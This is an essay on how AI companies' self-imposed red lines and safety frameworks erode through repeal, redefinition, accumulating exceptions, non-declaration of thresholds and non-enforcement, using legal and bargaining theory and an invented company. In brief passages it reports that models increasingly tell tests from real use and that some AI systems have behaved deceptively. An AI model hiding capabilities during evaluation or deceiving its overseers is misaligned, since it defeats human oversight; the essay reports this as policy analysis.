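# Why AI companies' self-imposed red lines erode, and which designs last

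## What a self-imposed red line is and the ways it can erode

A red line is a limit that a company publicly says it will not cross, or will not cross until it has met stated conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. In those fields one party usually holds another to the limit, whereas an AI company mostly holds itself to its own red line and can usually change it.

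AI companies have moved many of their red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026, seven reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action, and several of the reviewers share its worries, so their judgments are hardly neutral, but anyone can compare the companies' old and new public texts. Other red lines have held, including some that seriously hurt the company that kept them, and nobody has a settled explanation for the difference.

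Red lines come in two families. A use restriction limits what customers may do with a model: OpenAI, for instance, prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in the model itself that triggers a duty to add safeguards, slow down or stop. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI calls that level "High" and undertakes not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. (The vocabulary varies. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and Anthropic once wrote of "red line" capabilities, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.)

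*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a company can test for a capability before release, whereas anyone enforcing a limit on use has to wait until misconduct has occurred. Pressure on use restrictions tends to come from a customer who wants the prohibited use, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, while pressure on capability thresholds comes from the company's own wish to release its next product.

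### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

Companies usually build a capability threshold into an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". In one example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), X is the ability to coach a malicious amateur until that person has a substantial chance (above 10%, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The amateur has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Y is to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and to store the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs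 appear.

A red line appeals partly because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same promise. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to do little more than some testing. But this also means a company gives up little when it signs and has to make the sacrifices later, possibly when a finished product is waiting for release.

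It is hard to find out whether the "if" has come true. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle it, which is to give amateurs a laboratory and a model and see whether they produce a weapon. Testers instead use harmless laboratory tasks or, most often, question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, so somebody has to judge what the result means.

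A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes its capability thresholds and safeguards. The earliest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision.

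The people who write these documents, interpret them, run the tests and amend the text mostly work for the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same two people propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

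At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and also appoints the group's members. Leadership may act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI also has a companion document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company promises to publish its reasons for material changes to that document within 30 days of making them, so the explanation may come after the change. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness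 team* (Constantin, 2026).

This arrangement leaves much to the judgment of a few people whose company has a stake in the outcome. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, "no external body could object, demand justification, or impose consequences". Some checks exist. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, an outside firm reviews the company's compliance with its own procedures about once a year, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports.

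### Five forms of erosion

A red line erodes when it constrains the company less, whether or not its wording changes. Erosion takes five main forms. An invented company, Larkfield, which sells a general-purpose model and has published several red lines, can illustrate them all.

The simplest form of erosion is repeal. A hypothetical company, Larkfield, might promise never to sell face recognition to police forces, then delete the promise and tell the press. Anthropic repealed a red line in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

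Narrowing by redefinition keeps a red line's wording but shrinks its meaning. Larkfield bans "mass surveillance". When a data broker asks it to analyse the phone locations of an entire city, Larkfield's lawyers define surveillance as collecting data, so the ban doesn't cover analysing data that somebody else collected. Actual redefinitions tend to be more technical. In May 2025 Anthropic changed which thieves its ASL-3 security standard, used for its more dangerous models, had to protect against. The previous text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, while the new one excluded sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat in question came far more from users who trick a model into helping them than from stolen weights.

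Exceptions can also accumulate. Larkfield forbids military use, then exempts the translation of field manuals, then logistics, then the planning of supply flights into a combat zone, and eventually the ranking of targets near the flight path. None of these exemptions looks like the end of the ban, yet after the last one it is hard to say what the ban still forbids. Bargaining theorists use the term "salami tactics" for crossing a line in steps too small to provoke a response.

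A capability threshold can fail even if its wording never changes, because the company can refuse to declare that a model has reached it. Larkfield has promised to stop when a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Its new model passes nine of ten test modules. Management calls the tenth inconclusive, commissions a six-month study and releases the model the following week, on the grounds that it has not officially reached the threshold.

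Real frameworks allow this. At OpenAI, the finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That is sensible, because single tests can mislead, but it means outsiders cannot reproduce the decision. In July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that, on his reading, a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the criteria for "Critical", the level above High (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). OpenAI first applied that label in September, to a model called Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). A company acting in good faith may also fail to notice that a model has reached a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities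 could go undetected before release.

The last form of erosion is non-enforcement. Larkfield's terms forbid customers from letting the model decide whom to fire. When a newspaper reports that a large retailer does this, Larkfield says it takes its terms seriously but renews the contract. Promises about a company's own conduct can also lapse quietly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had accepted the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

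Of the five kinds of erosion, only repeal necessarily involves a visible deletion from the text. Counting deleted promises will therefore miss much of the erosion and tend to make companies look better if they keep a red line in writing but ignore it.

### Telling erosion from justified revision

The science of testing models is young, and a company that finds it has set a red line in the wrong place should correct it. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. A model that reached the threshold would now prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the threshold while still working out the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it first had in mind did not require the stronger standard. To an outsider,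 a change like this could reflect either learning or convenience, and three questions help to tell which.

A company's reason for changing a red line is weaker if the company could have foreseen it when it made the promise. An unexpected scientific finding is a good reason to revise, but an expected difficulty is a poor one, because the promise was meant to hold despite it. Competition is harder to judge. As early as 2024, the Carnegie Endowment primer warned that less careful developers could race ahead, and it suggested an escape clause for this, meaning a written condition under which the company may suspend the commitment. A company that left out such a clause can hardly claim that its rivals' progress was unforeseeable.

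One test of a change to a red line is whether the company announced it before the line began to bind, meaning before keeping it would require the company to give something up. Few people will suspect that a company loosened a threshold to allow a particular launch if it did so a year before any model came near that threshold, but most will if it did so only a week before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, which is late by this test. In OpenAI's defence, it had already said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it described the new safeguards as stronger than the old ones.

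The announcement also has to name the specific commitment that changed. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later wordings of company frameworks, records the removal of a commitment to delete model weights. The accompanying post announced the end of hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one.

The published text is an imperfect guide to whether protection has fallen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. Unless companies publish change logs with reasons, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening, and this uncertainty matters most when a change comes close to a major release.

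The questions can give mixed answers when applied to a real revision. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the development of AI. Under the new wording, steady overall progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI tools. When it published the change, the company explained that it wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". That difficulty seems real, and perhaps nobody foresaw this version of it. The timing is harder to assess, because Anthropic itself determines how close its models are to the threshold. The change could also weaken protection, because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted risk report, and a narrower definition could delay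 that requirement. This case is some way from the clearest kind of erosion, in which a company cites a foreseeable reason, acts late and ends up with weaker safeguards.

### Durability and its rival explanations

A red line is durable if it survives pressure. A line is under pressure when somebody with something to offer wants it crossed, or when keeping it would lose the company money, time or a customer. A line that nobody has tried to cross is untested, however old it is. If Larkfield promised never to install its model in a submarine and kept its word for thirty years, nobody would learn much about Larkfield. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, pending adequate safeguards, was untested in April 2025 because the company had no such model. The test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Counting only tested lines leaves much less evidence,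 but it is safer because a company may draw its boldest lines where it expects no pressure.

There are six competing explanations for why some red lines survive. The first, from legal theory, is that a rule whose content the company fixes in advance leaves less room for convenient readings than a standard such as "acceptable risk", which somebody has to interpret each time it is applied. Second, bargaining theorists expect a line to hold at a point that stands out to everyone, such as "none at all", because any other stopping place invites haggling. A third explanation is that publicity protects a line, since a company that breaks a public promise damages its standing with the employees, customers and officials who heard it. A fourth is that a line's survival depends on the procedure for exceptions and amendments, especially who may grant them and how easily. Fifth, sceptics of fixed lines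 argue that a company should not bind itself unconditionally while its rivals carry on, and that only commitments with room for revision will last. The sixth explanation is that a line lasts only if someone outside the company can enforce it.

Several of these could be true at once, but they call for conflicting designs. For example, a company that gives up the power to amend a line can no longer correct it.

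## The view that precise rules outlast vague standards

The first explanation of why some red lines last comes from a long-running legal argument over whether to write laws as rules or as standards. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) illustrates the difference with a police officer. If she may ticket drivers only for going faster than fifty-five miles per hour, she is applying a rule and only has to find out how fast a car was going. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she is applying a standard and also has to decide what safe driving is. People who favour precise red lines expect a company to find a rule harder to evade than a standard.

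### Why precision might help

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) takes the term "formal realizability" from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolph von Ihering. A law has this quality to the extent that it requires officials to respond in a set way to facts that are easy to recognise. A law that lets people make binding contracts at 21 has a great deal of it, since a judge needs only a birth certificate, while a law that depends on whether a person was mature enough to choose freely has hardly any.

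Kennedy reports that legal theorists have generally agreed that such rules help people predict what officials will do and make it harder for officials to act secretly on improper grounds, such as political bias. The check on officials matters more for red lines. When a rule is clear, "everyone will know whether the judge is applying it", and Kennedy expects the judge to then acknowledge how much power he has and use it more cautiously.

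Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, promises not to release any model that passes more than eight of its ten weapons tests, and that its new model passes nine. Anyone who sees the results can tell that a release would break the promise. If Larkfield had promised only to keep risk at an acceptable level, its managers could decide that nine passes are acceptable given the company's other precautions, and release the model. They might well believe it, because people with a finished product waiting tend to find reassuring arguments convincing, and the word "acceptable" is vague enough to allow many such arguments.

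Precision also helps when one group writes a limit and another has to apply it. Kennedy imagines a court that thinks the police care too little about suspects' rights. If the court could decide every case itself, it might well prefer a standard. But the police apply the law first, and they could empty a standard of meaning without ever openly defying it, so the court orders them to notify suspects of their rights before questioning them. A company's founders or board may be in a similar position if they worry about what managers will do some years later with a launch date approaching. (Kennedy adds that a superior who can cheaply review every decision may get more obedience from a standard, because nervous subordinates will try to guess what the superior wants. A board that meets a few times a year can't do that.)

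Replacing a rule with a standard can also quietly loosen it. In another of Kennedy's examples, a court has always struck down laws that interfere with freedom of contract, and some new judges dislike this. They can announce that the constitution forbids only "unreasonable" interference. They don't have to overrule any earlier cases, because they can redescribe each one as a finding that the law was unreasonable. Larkfield could do the same by changing "no military use" to "no irresponsible military use". It could then describe every contract it ever refused as irresponsible and still accept most of the contracts it now wants.

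### Following a rule when it seems wrong

Precise rules give the wrong result in some cases. Legislators set a minimum driving age of sixteen because they want responsible drivers, but age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Schauer thinks any rule can fail in these ways, because a rule is a generalisation and there can always be someone it doesn't fit.

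In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) argues that what makes something a rule is that people follow it even when a particular case seems to justify an exception. He calls this entrenchment. Someone who treats the driving age as a rule of thumb will make an exception for each careful fifteen-year-old, and will then be deciding every case on its merits, regardless of the age limit of sixteen. Likewise, a company that keeps a threshold only when it independently agrees that the model is dangerous would have held back the same models without any threshold.

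Schauer argues that it can make sense to follow a rule even when the result looks wrong, because people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes, and may make more of them. He compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that produces ten. The first is better, even though in each of its six failures an observer can say that common sense would have done better. He also thinks a decision-maker can reasonably commit herself to a rule in advance, for fear that she will underestimate how likely she is to be wrong. This reasoning fits an AI company well, because its errors of judgement are unlikely to be random when its revenue depends on deciding that models are safe enough to sell.

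Rules also make it matter less who is in charge. A 1993 review of *Playing by the Rules* in the Alberta Law Review quotes Schauer's remark that deciding by rule reduces the difference "that a change in personnel would make". A company might want this if it expects its leaders to be replaced or to change their minds. But rules also bias decisions towards the past. In another review of the book, *Playing By the Rules*, DeCew (1994) notes that Schauer himself calls rule-based decision-making conservative in the non-political sense. This bias is reassuring if the company's early judgement was its best, but much less so if it wrote its thresholds before anyone knew how to test for the dangers.

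### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow (1992) makes an economic argument for rules in *Rules Versus Standards*. He distinguishes rules from standards by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and courts give a standard its content afterwards. Writing a good rule takes research at the start. A standard is quick to write, but anyone who later has to interpret it must do some of that research, including people who only want advice on whether they may do something. So the choice depends largely on how often people will use the law.

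Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody uses it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. After n uses the totals are:

- rule: 100 + n
- standard: 10 + 5n

The two total costs are equal when 4n = 90, or n = 22.5, so the rule is cheaper from the twenty-third use onwards. After ten uses, the rule has cost 110 and the standard 60; after a hundred, the totals are 200 and 510.

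On these figures, a company should write its use restrictions as rules, because staff and customers consult them constantly. Capability thresholds look different, because a company may apply one only a few times a year, when it has a new model to assess, and may have to rewrite it as the science of testing changes. If the company had to spend 100 rewriting the rule in this example after every twenty uses, the rule would never become cheaper than the standard. Each batch of twenty uses would cost 120 under the rule and 100 under the standard, not counting the initial cost of writing the standard.

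Kaplow's comparison is about cost and does not show that rules last longer. That conclusion needs a further assumption. A plausible one is that more people will check a rule if checking it costs little, so a company that breaks it is more likely to get caught. But Kaplow's model leaves out the expense that wears down red lines, which is the income a company loses by keeping them. If refusing a contract would lose Larkfield 10,000, its managers will hardly care whether interpreting the line costs them 1 or 5. Finding out whether precise pledges at technology companies have outlived vague ones requires looking at the historical record.

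Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A company could refine a crude threshold, perhaps by setting separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and still fix everything in advance. But Kennedy points out that if a country sets different ages for voting, drinking, driving, contracting and marrying, people start to argue about which age applies to a borderline case. A framework with a dozen finely drawn thresholds would invite the same arguments about which one applies to a new model.

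### Rules decay too

After setting out the case for rules, Kennedy explains how they break down. The clearer and more general a rule is, the harder it is for a judge to apply it in an extreme case where the result is plainly unfair. So the judge makes an exception that at first seems harmless, reads the facts generously, or invents a second rule that undoes the first. Under one rule of contract law, for example, a promise to give the other party more than the contract required was not binding, since the other party gave nothing new in return. Judges who thought such a promise fair could find that the two sides had implicitly cancelled their old contract and made another on the new terms. Each time a judge avoids the rule, it seems more unjust to apply it strictly to the next person. In the end, the rule's results may be harder to predict than those of an openly vague standard would have been.

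Larkfield could easily do this. Its policy might sensibly exempt minor updates to an approved model from new weapons tests. A year later, the company could call its next big model an update and skip the tests.

Two American railway cases show a precise rule being made and then cut back. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), a train had killed a man who drove in daylight onto a crossing he knew well. Courts often let juries decide whether a driver had taken due care, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought judges should set the rule themselves where the proper conduct was clear. He wrote that a driver knows "he must stop for the train not the train stop for him". If the driver cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near, he must "stop and get out of his vehicle", though Holmes expected this would seldom be necessary.

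John Pokora faced the same problem when he drove his truck across a railway crossing in Springfield, Illinois. According to Petersen's brief of *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co*, the crossing had four tracks and he could not see the main one. He stopped, tried to look and listen, heard nothing, and drove on without getting out. A train hit him. The trial judge ruled for the railway without letting the jury decide, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1934. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that whatever a driver saw on foot might be useless by the time he had returned to his truck and driven forward. He wrote that judges must base any fixed rule of prudence on "the facts of life", and may set one only where no reasonable person could doubt that breaking it was careless.

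Holmes's rule had lasted less than seven years. Ballotpedia's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co. (1934)* records a 9–0 vote, and six of the nine justices had sat with Holmes in 1927, so new appointments explain little of the reversal. The rule was clear enough, but it was bad advice for a driver in a fairly ordinary situation, and the justices who had approved it would not keep enforcing it once they saw the result.

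The rule did constrain some people while it lasted. The lower courts held Pokora to it, but the Supreme Court was free to cut it back because that court had made it. Schauer argues more generally that if an institution has the authority to set a rule aside whenever doing so would serve the rule's purpose, then it is not a rule for that institution. He also argues that rules have "little or no role to play" where one decision-maker does everything, and that they matter when different people have different jobs.

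This is a serious problem for the view that precise wording protects a self-imposed red line. An AI company writes, applies and can amend its own framework, so its leaders are in the position of the Supreme Court and its staff are in the position of the trial judge. A precise threshold can stop a project manager from quietly approving a release, but the company's leaders are entitled to change the threshold. Precision can make such a change more obvious. Cardozo, for example, had to explain in a published opinion why Holmes's rule went too far. If drivers had only ever been required to take "due care", a later court could have demanded less of them without retracting anything.

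In *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988), the property law scholar Carol Rose describes a longer pattern in which vaguer law ("mud") grows over hard-edged rules ("crystals"), and people then try to make the rules firm again. Under old English mortgages, a borrower who missed the repayment date lost the land, even if it was worth far more than the debt. Judges began to give late borrowers extra time. Lenders wanted to know when that time would end and tried to write firmer terms, but judges refused to enforce some of them. House sales followed a similar pattern. Buyers once bore the risk of almost any defect, until courts started requiring sellers to disclose hidden ones. Sellers responded by adding carefully worded disclaimers to their contracts.

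Rose thinks much of this depends on when people look at a rule. A clear rule seems obviously useful while people are planning, but softening it seems obviously fair to a judge facing someone who is about to lose a house over a small mistake. If-then commitments have the same problem, because by the time a company has to keep one, several of its own experts may think this particular model would be fine.

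The comparison is imperfect, and the differences make things look worse for AI companies. In Rose's cases, the judge who softened a rule had nothing to gain, whereas a company that softens its own threshold is excusing itself. Property law also became precise again partly because lenders and sellers disliked vague standards and could draft new contracts, but most of the people a dangerous model would harm have no contract with its developer.

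### Numerical thresholds and "acceptable risk"

The clearest thresholds in AI are numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A developer can estimate that figure fairly well, even before training starts. But the amount of computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less of it. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. As a result, increasingly dangerous models can fall below the threshold, even though the number is still clear.

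A developer can also aim just under a rule's numerical threshold. Kennedy says that rules let a "bad man" do as much harm as the wording permits, whereas a standard might keep him further from the limit because he can't be sure where a judge will set it. Standards have this advantage only when someone else is the judge, because a company that decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable doesn't face that uncertainty.

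Unlike a number, a standard such as "acceptable risk" still refers to danger when training methods change. If somebody discovers a new route to a weapon, a company with a standard can take that into account at once, without amending its policy. But it can also take into account that the route is speculative, that a rival's model is worse and that the benefits of release are large. Each of these points may be reasonable, yet together they can justify almost any release, and it would be hard to identify the release at which the company broke its word.

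Some commitments look more precise than they are. The Carnegie Endowment's 10% threshold for help with weapons gives an exact figure for a chance that nobody can measure directly. In Kennedy's terms, this is a covert standard. OpenAI's promise to hold back a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk also requires judgement, in this case about whether the safeguards are enough. Critics have found ambiguity in Anthropic's thresholds too. Judging how strong a red line is therefore requires knowing who could check it and by what means, not just what number it sets.

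The speed of change in AI does not settle whether precise rules outlast vague standards, because people draw opposite conclusions from change. Kennedy describes one constitutional scholar who argued that shifting moral views on unmarried mothers called for case-by-case decisions, and two other writers who argued that moral uncertainty about severely ill newborns made rigid rules essential. He could think of no principle that reconciled the two arguments. Precise wording also does not always produce predictable decisions. Kennedy mentions that the drafters of the American commercial code chose terms like "good faith" because they expected these to be more predictable than the technical rules they replaced.

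One compromise is to give a rule presumptive force. Schauer describes a decision-maker who follows the rule unless there is a reason "of great strength" against it. A slightly better result in the case at hand isn't enough. The AI Act treats its compute threshold in roughly this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is exceptional, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends heavily on who decides whether a reason is strong enough. If the company decides, the presumption could weaken over time in the way Kennedy describes.

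Precision probably helps most when a company can name exactly what it wants to prevent. A promise not to sell face recognition to police forces has few borderline cases, and a journalist with a copy of the sales contract could show that the company had broken it. Precision helps less when the company has to use a test score or an amount of computation as a proxy for danger, because honest and self-serving reasons for revising the line then tend to arise at the same time.

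### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known demand for clearer limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

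Among their reasons were the risks of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and human rights abuses. They observed that some AI systems had already behaved deceptively while developers were giving them more freedom to act. They warned that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder within a few years, and they urged governments to act before it does. They also wanted "clear and verifiable" lines that would build on companies' voluntary promises and hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

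The call does not specify exactly where the lines should go. Its organisers have offered examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that can copy themselves without human approval. These examples differ considerably in how easily anyone could check them. An inspector can at least ask what role a system has in a chain of command, but testers have to infer whether it can self-replicate from uncertain results. Agreeing that lines should be clear is much easier than writing clear ones, and over 200 people could sign the call without having settled how to write them.

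Still, the signatories asked for verification and enforcement as well as clarity. They also addressed governments, which would take the power to amend a line away from the company that has to obey it. In Schauer's account, that division of roles gives a rule its force.

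## The view that lines hold at obvious stopping points

People who favour the second explanation of why red lines last expect a line to hold where everyone can see a difference in kind between one side and the other. They think precision alone gives a manager little reason to stop at a line. Larkfield's promise to hold back any model that passes more than eight of its ten weapons tests is clear, but a manager whose model passes nine may reasonably ask why the limit is eight.

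### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. In one puzzle, two people have to meet in New York on a given day but have not agreed on a place or a time. Most of the people he asked in New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another puzzle, players won a prize if they named the same side of a coin as their partner. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific, but these people did far better than they would have by guessing at random.

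Noon and Grand Central are focal points, outcomes that people converge on because they stand out and each person expects the others to see them. A focal point need not be fair, convenient or the best choice, but it usually has to be unique. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

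Focal points also matter when people want different things. Schelling asked pairs of players to each write down a claim to part of $100 without talking. They got what they claimed only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed $50. In a harder game, players acted as two military commanders who each wanted as much land as possible without a battle. Each had to decide where his troops would stop without knowing the other's decision. About two-thirds of the players drew their line along the river that crossed the map. The other 15 drew 14 different lines.

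Schelling thought something similar happens in negotiations where people can talk. Each side would usually give up a little more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so one concession invites a demand for the next. A negotiator therefore needs a stopping place the other side will recognise. Someone who has been asking for 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold firm, even if there is no great argument for 50, because he can at least ask, "If not here, where?" If he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep sliding.

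A company is in much the same position when a customer wants a prohibited use. If Larkfield refuses all military work, a general can see where it has chosen to stop. But if it already does a fifth of what the general wants, its managers will struggle to explain why they won't do a quarter.

### "None" and "some"

Schelling used focal points to explain why countries sometimes limit how they fight. The armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could understand a limit of "no gas" without discussing it. A more complicated limit might have made sense, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, but enemies who could not discuss it would have had to guess which limit the other side had in mind.

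Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, reprints long passages from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in the Korean War, and Schelling doubted that it could have used just a few. "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" he asked. If a general could drop one on a uniquely important bridge, he would soon find a second target almost as important. Schelling knew that a small nuclear bomb might be no more powerful than a large load of ordinary explosives, but not using nuclear weapons was still a usable limit because everybody thought of them as different.

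Limits like this can grow stronger with age. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that no country had used an atomic weapon against another for nineteen years, and that using one now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought the nineteen years were part of what made the decision so serious. Even an arbitrary line can become a focal point if it is already on everybody's map, like the 38th parallel in Korea. By the same reasoning, the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could become harder to move as more people come to rely on it, although nothing special happens to a model at that point.

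These cases differ greatly from a company's promise about its own conduct. An army that used gas could expect its enemy to use gas in return, and Schelling thought that the limit depended on this threat. Larkfield has no enemy that will retaliate in kind. Its employees, customers and critics might punish it, but they first have to coordinate. An engineer who dislikes a new contract may be unwilling to protest alone. She can be fairly sure that her colleagues have noticed too if Larkfield has just broken a flat ban, but not if it has slightly raised a limit. Schelling suggested that some leaderless revolts work like this, because people need a signal so clear that each can count on the others to act on it.

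He thought his analysis showed where enemies should look for a limit both could accept, not how likely they were to find one, and he did not claim that obvious limits usually hold. The limit also held for both gas and nuclear weapons, so those cases can't show how often obvious limits fail.

### Salami tactics

A line with no natural stopping place is vulnerable to salami tactics, in which someone crosses it one small step at a time. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says that a child must have invented them. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, reasoning that he is not yet "in" the water. If his parents accept this, he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. Then he starts wading, at first no deeper, and later a little deeper now and then, arguing that it all averages out. Soon his parents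 are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The tactic works because each step seems too small to justify the risk of resisting it. No government is likely to start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. The challenger can also call the first step an accident and withdraw it if anyone objects. If nobody does, the new position becomes normal. The challenger then takes the next step from there, and the defender has to explain why he objects to it after accepting a nearly identical one.

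A limit on an amount is especially easy to raise in small steps. Suppose that Larkfield lets each government customer use its model to track up to 1,000 people at once, and reviews the limit twice a year. At each review the customers ask for more, and Larkfield raises the limit by 20%. It goes from 1,000 to 1,200, then 1,440, then 1,728, and after four years it is about 4,300. Even if Larkfield's staff would protest any increase of 50% or more, they never do, because each increase is only 20%. They would have protested at the third review if they had compared the new limit with the original one instead of the previous one.

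This can't happen if Larkfield refuses to let governments track anyone, since 20% more than nothing is still nothing. Somebody at the company has to decide to start, and everyone who hears about it will recognise it as a decision. Larkfield may still go ahead, and once it allows some tracking, it has no obvious place to stop. A ban may therefore last longer than a numerical limit but then collapse more completely. Schelling thought a country at war might accept a limited defeat because, if it broke the one limit both sides recognised, they might not find another in time.

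*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand their influence without starting a major war, identifies five conditions that make the approach attractive: retaliation would hurt whoever retaliates, reversal is unlikely, each grab is easy, the challenger can calm fears that it will want more, and there is more to gain. A company that wants to loosen its policy may well meet all five. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary, and the company is unlikely to withdraw a product that is selling. Editing a web page takes minutes, management can describe each edit as a clarification, and there is usually another customer to gain.

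Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union got away with small steps in Cuba for a long time and apparently did not realise that the United States would tolerate only so much. He also suggested that a defender who occasionally overreacts can protect even a vague line, because challengers don't know which step will provoke him. Employees who once revolted over a minor contract might have this effect on their managers, though a company could hardly plan on it.

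### Red lines between states

The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, tested a related theory on disputes between countries. He studied the fait accompli, in which a state takes something and leaves its opponent to accept the loss or escalate. He collected data on all land grabs of this kind since 1918 and found that states gained territory this way far more often than by threatening another state into giving it up. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries' main territories.

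Altman also used declassified documents to study the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many scholars explain such crises as contests to prove who is more willing to fight. He found that states also looked for gaps in each other's red lines, so that they could take as much as possible without openly attacking. Someone at an AI company who wants a contract but does not want to break the company's policy has a similar incentive to look for gaps.

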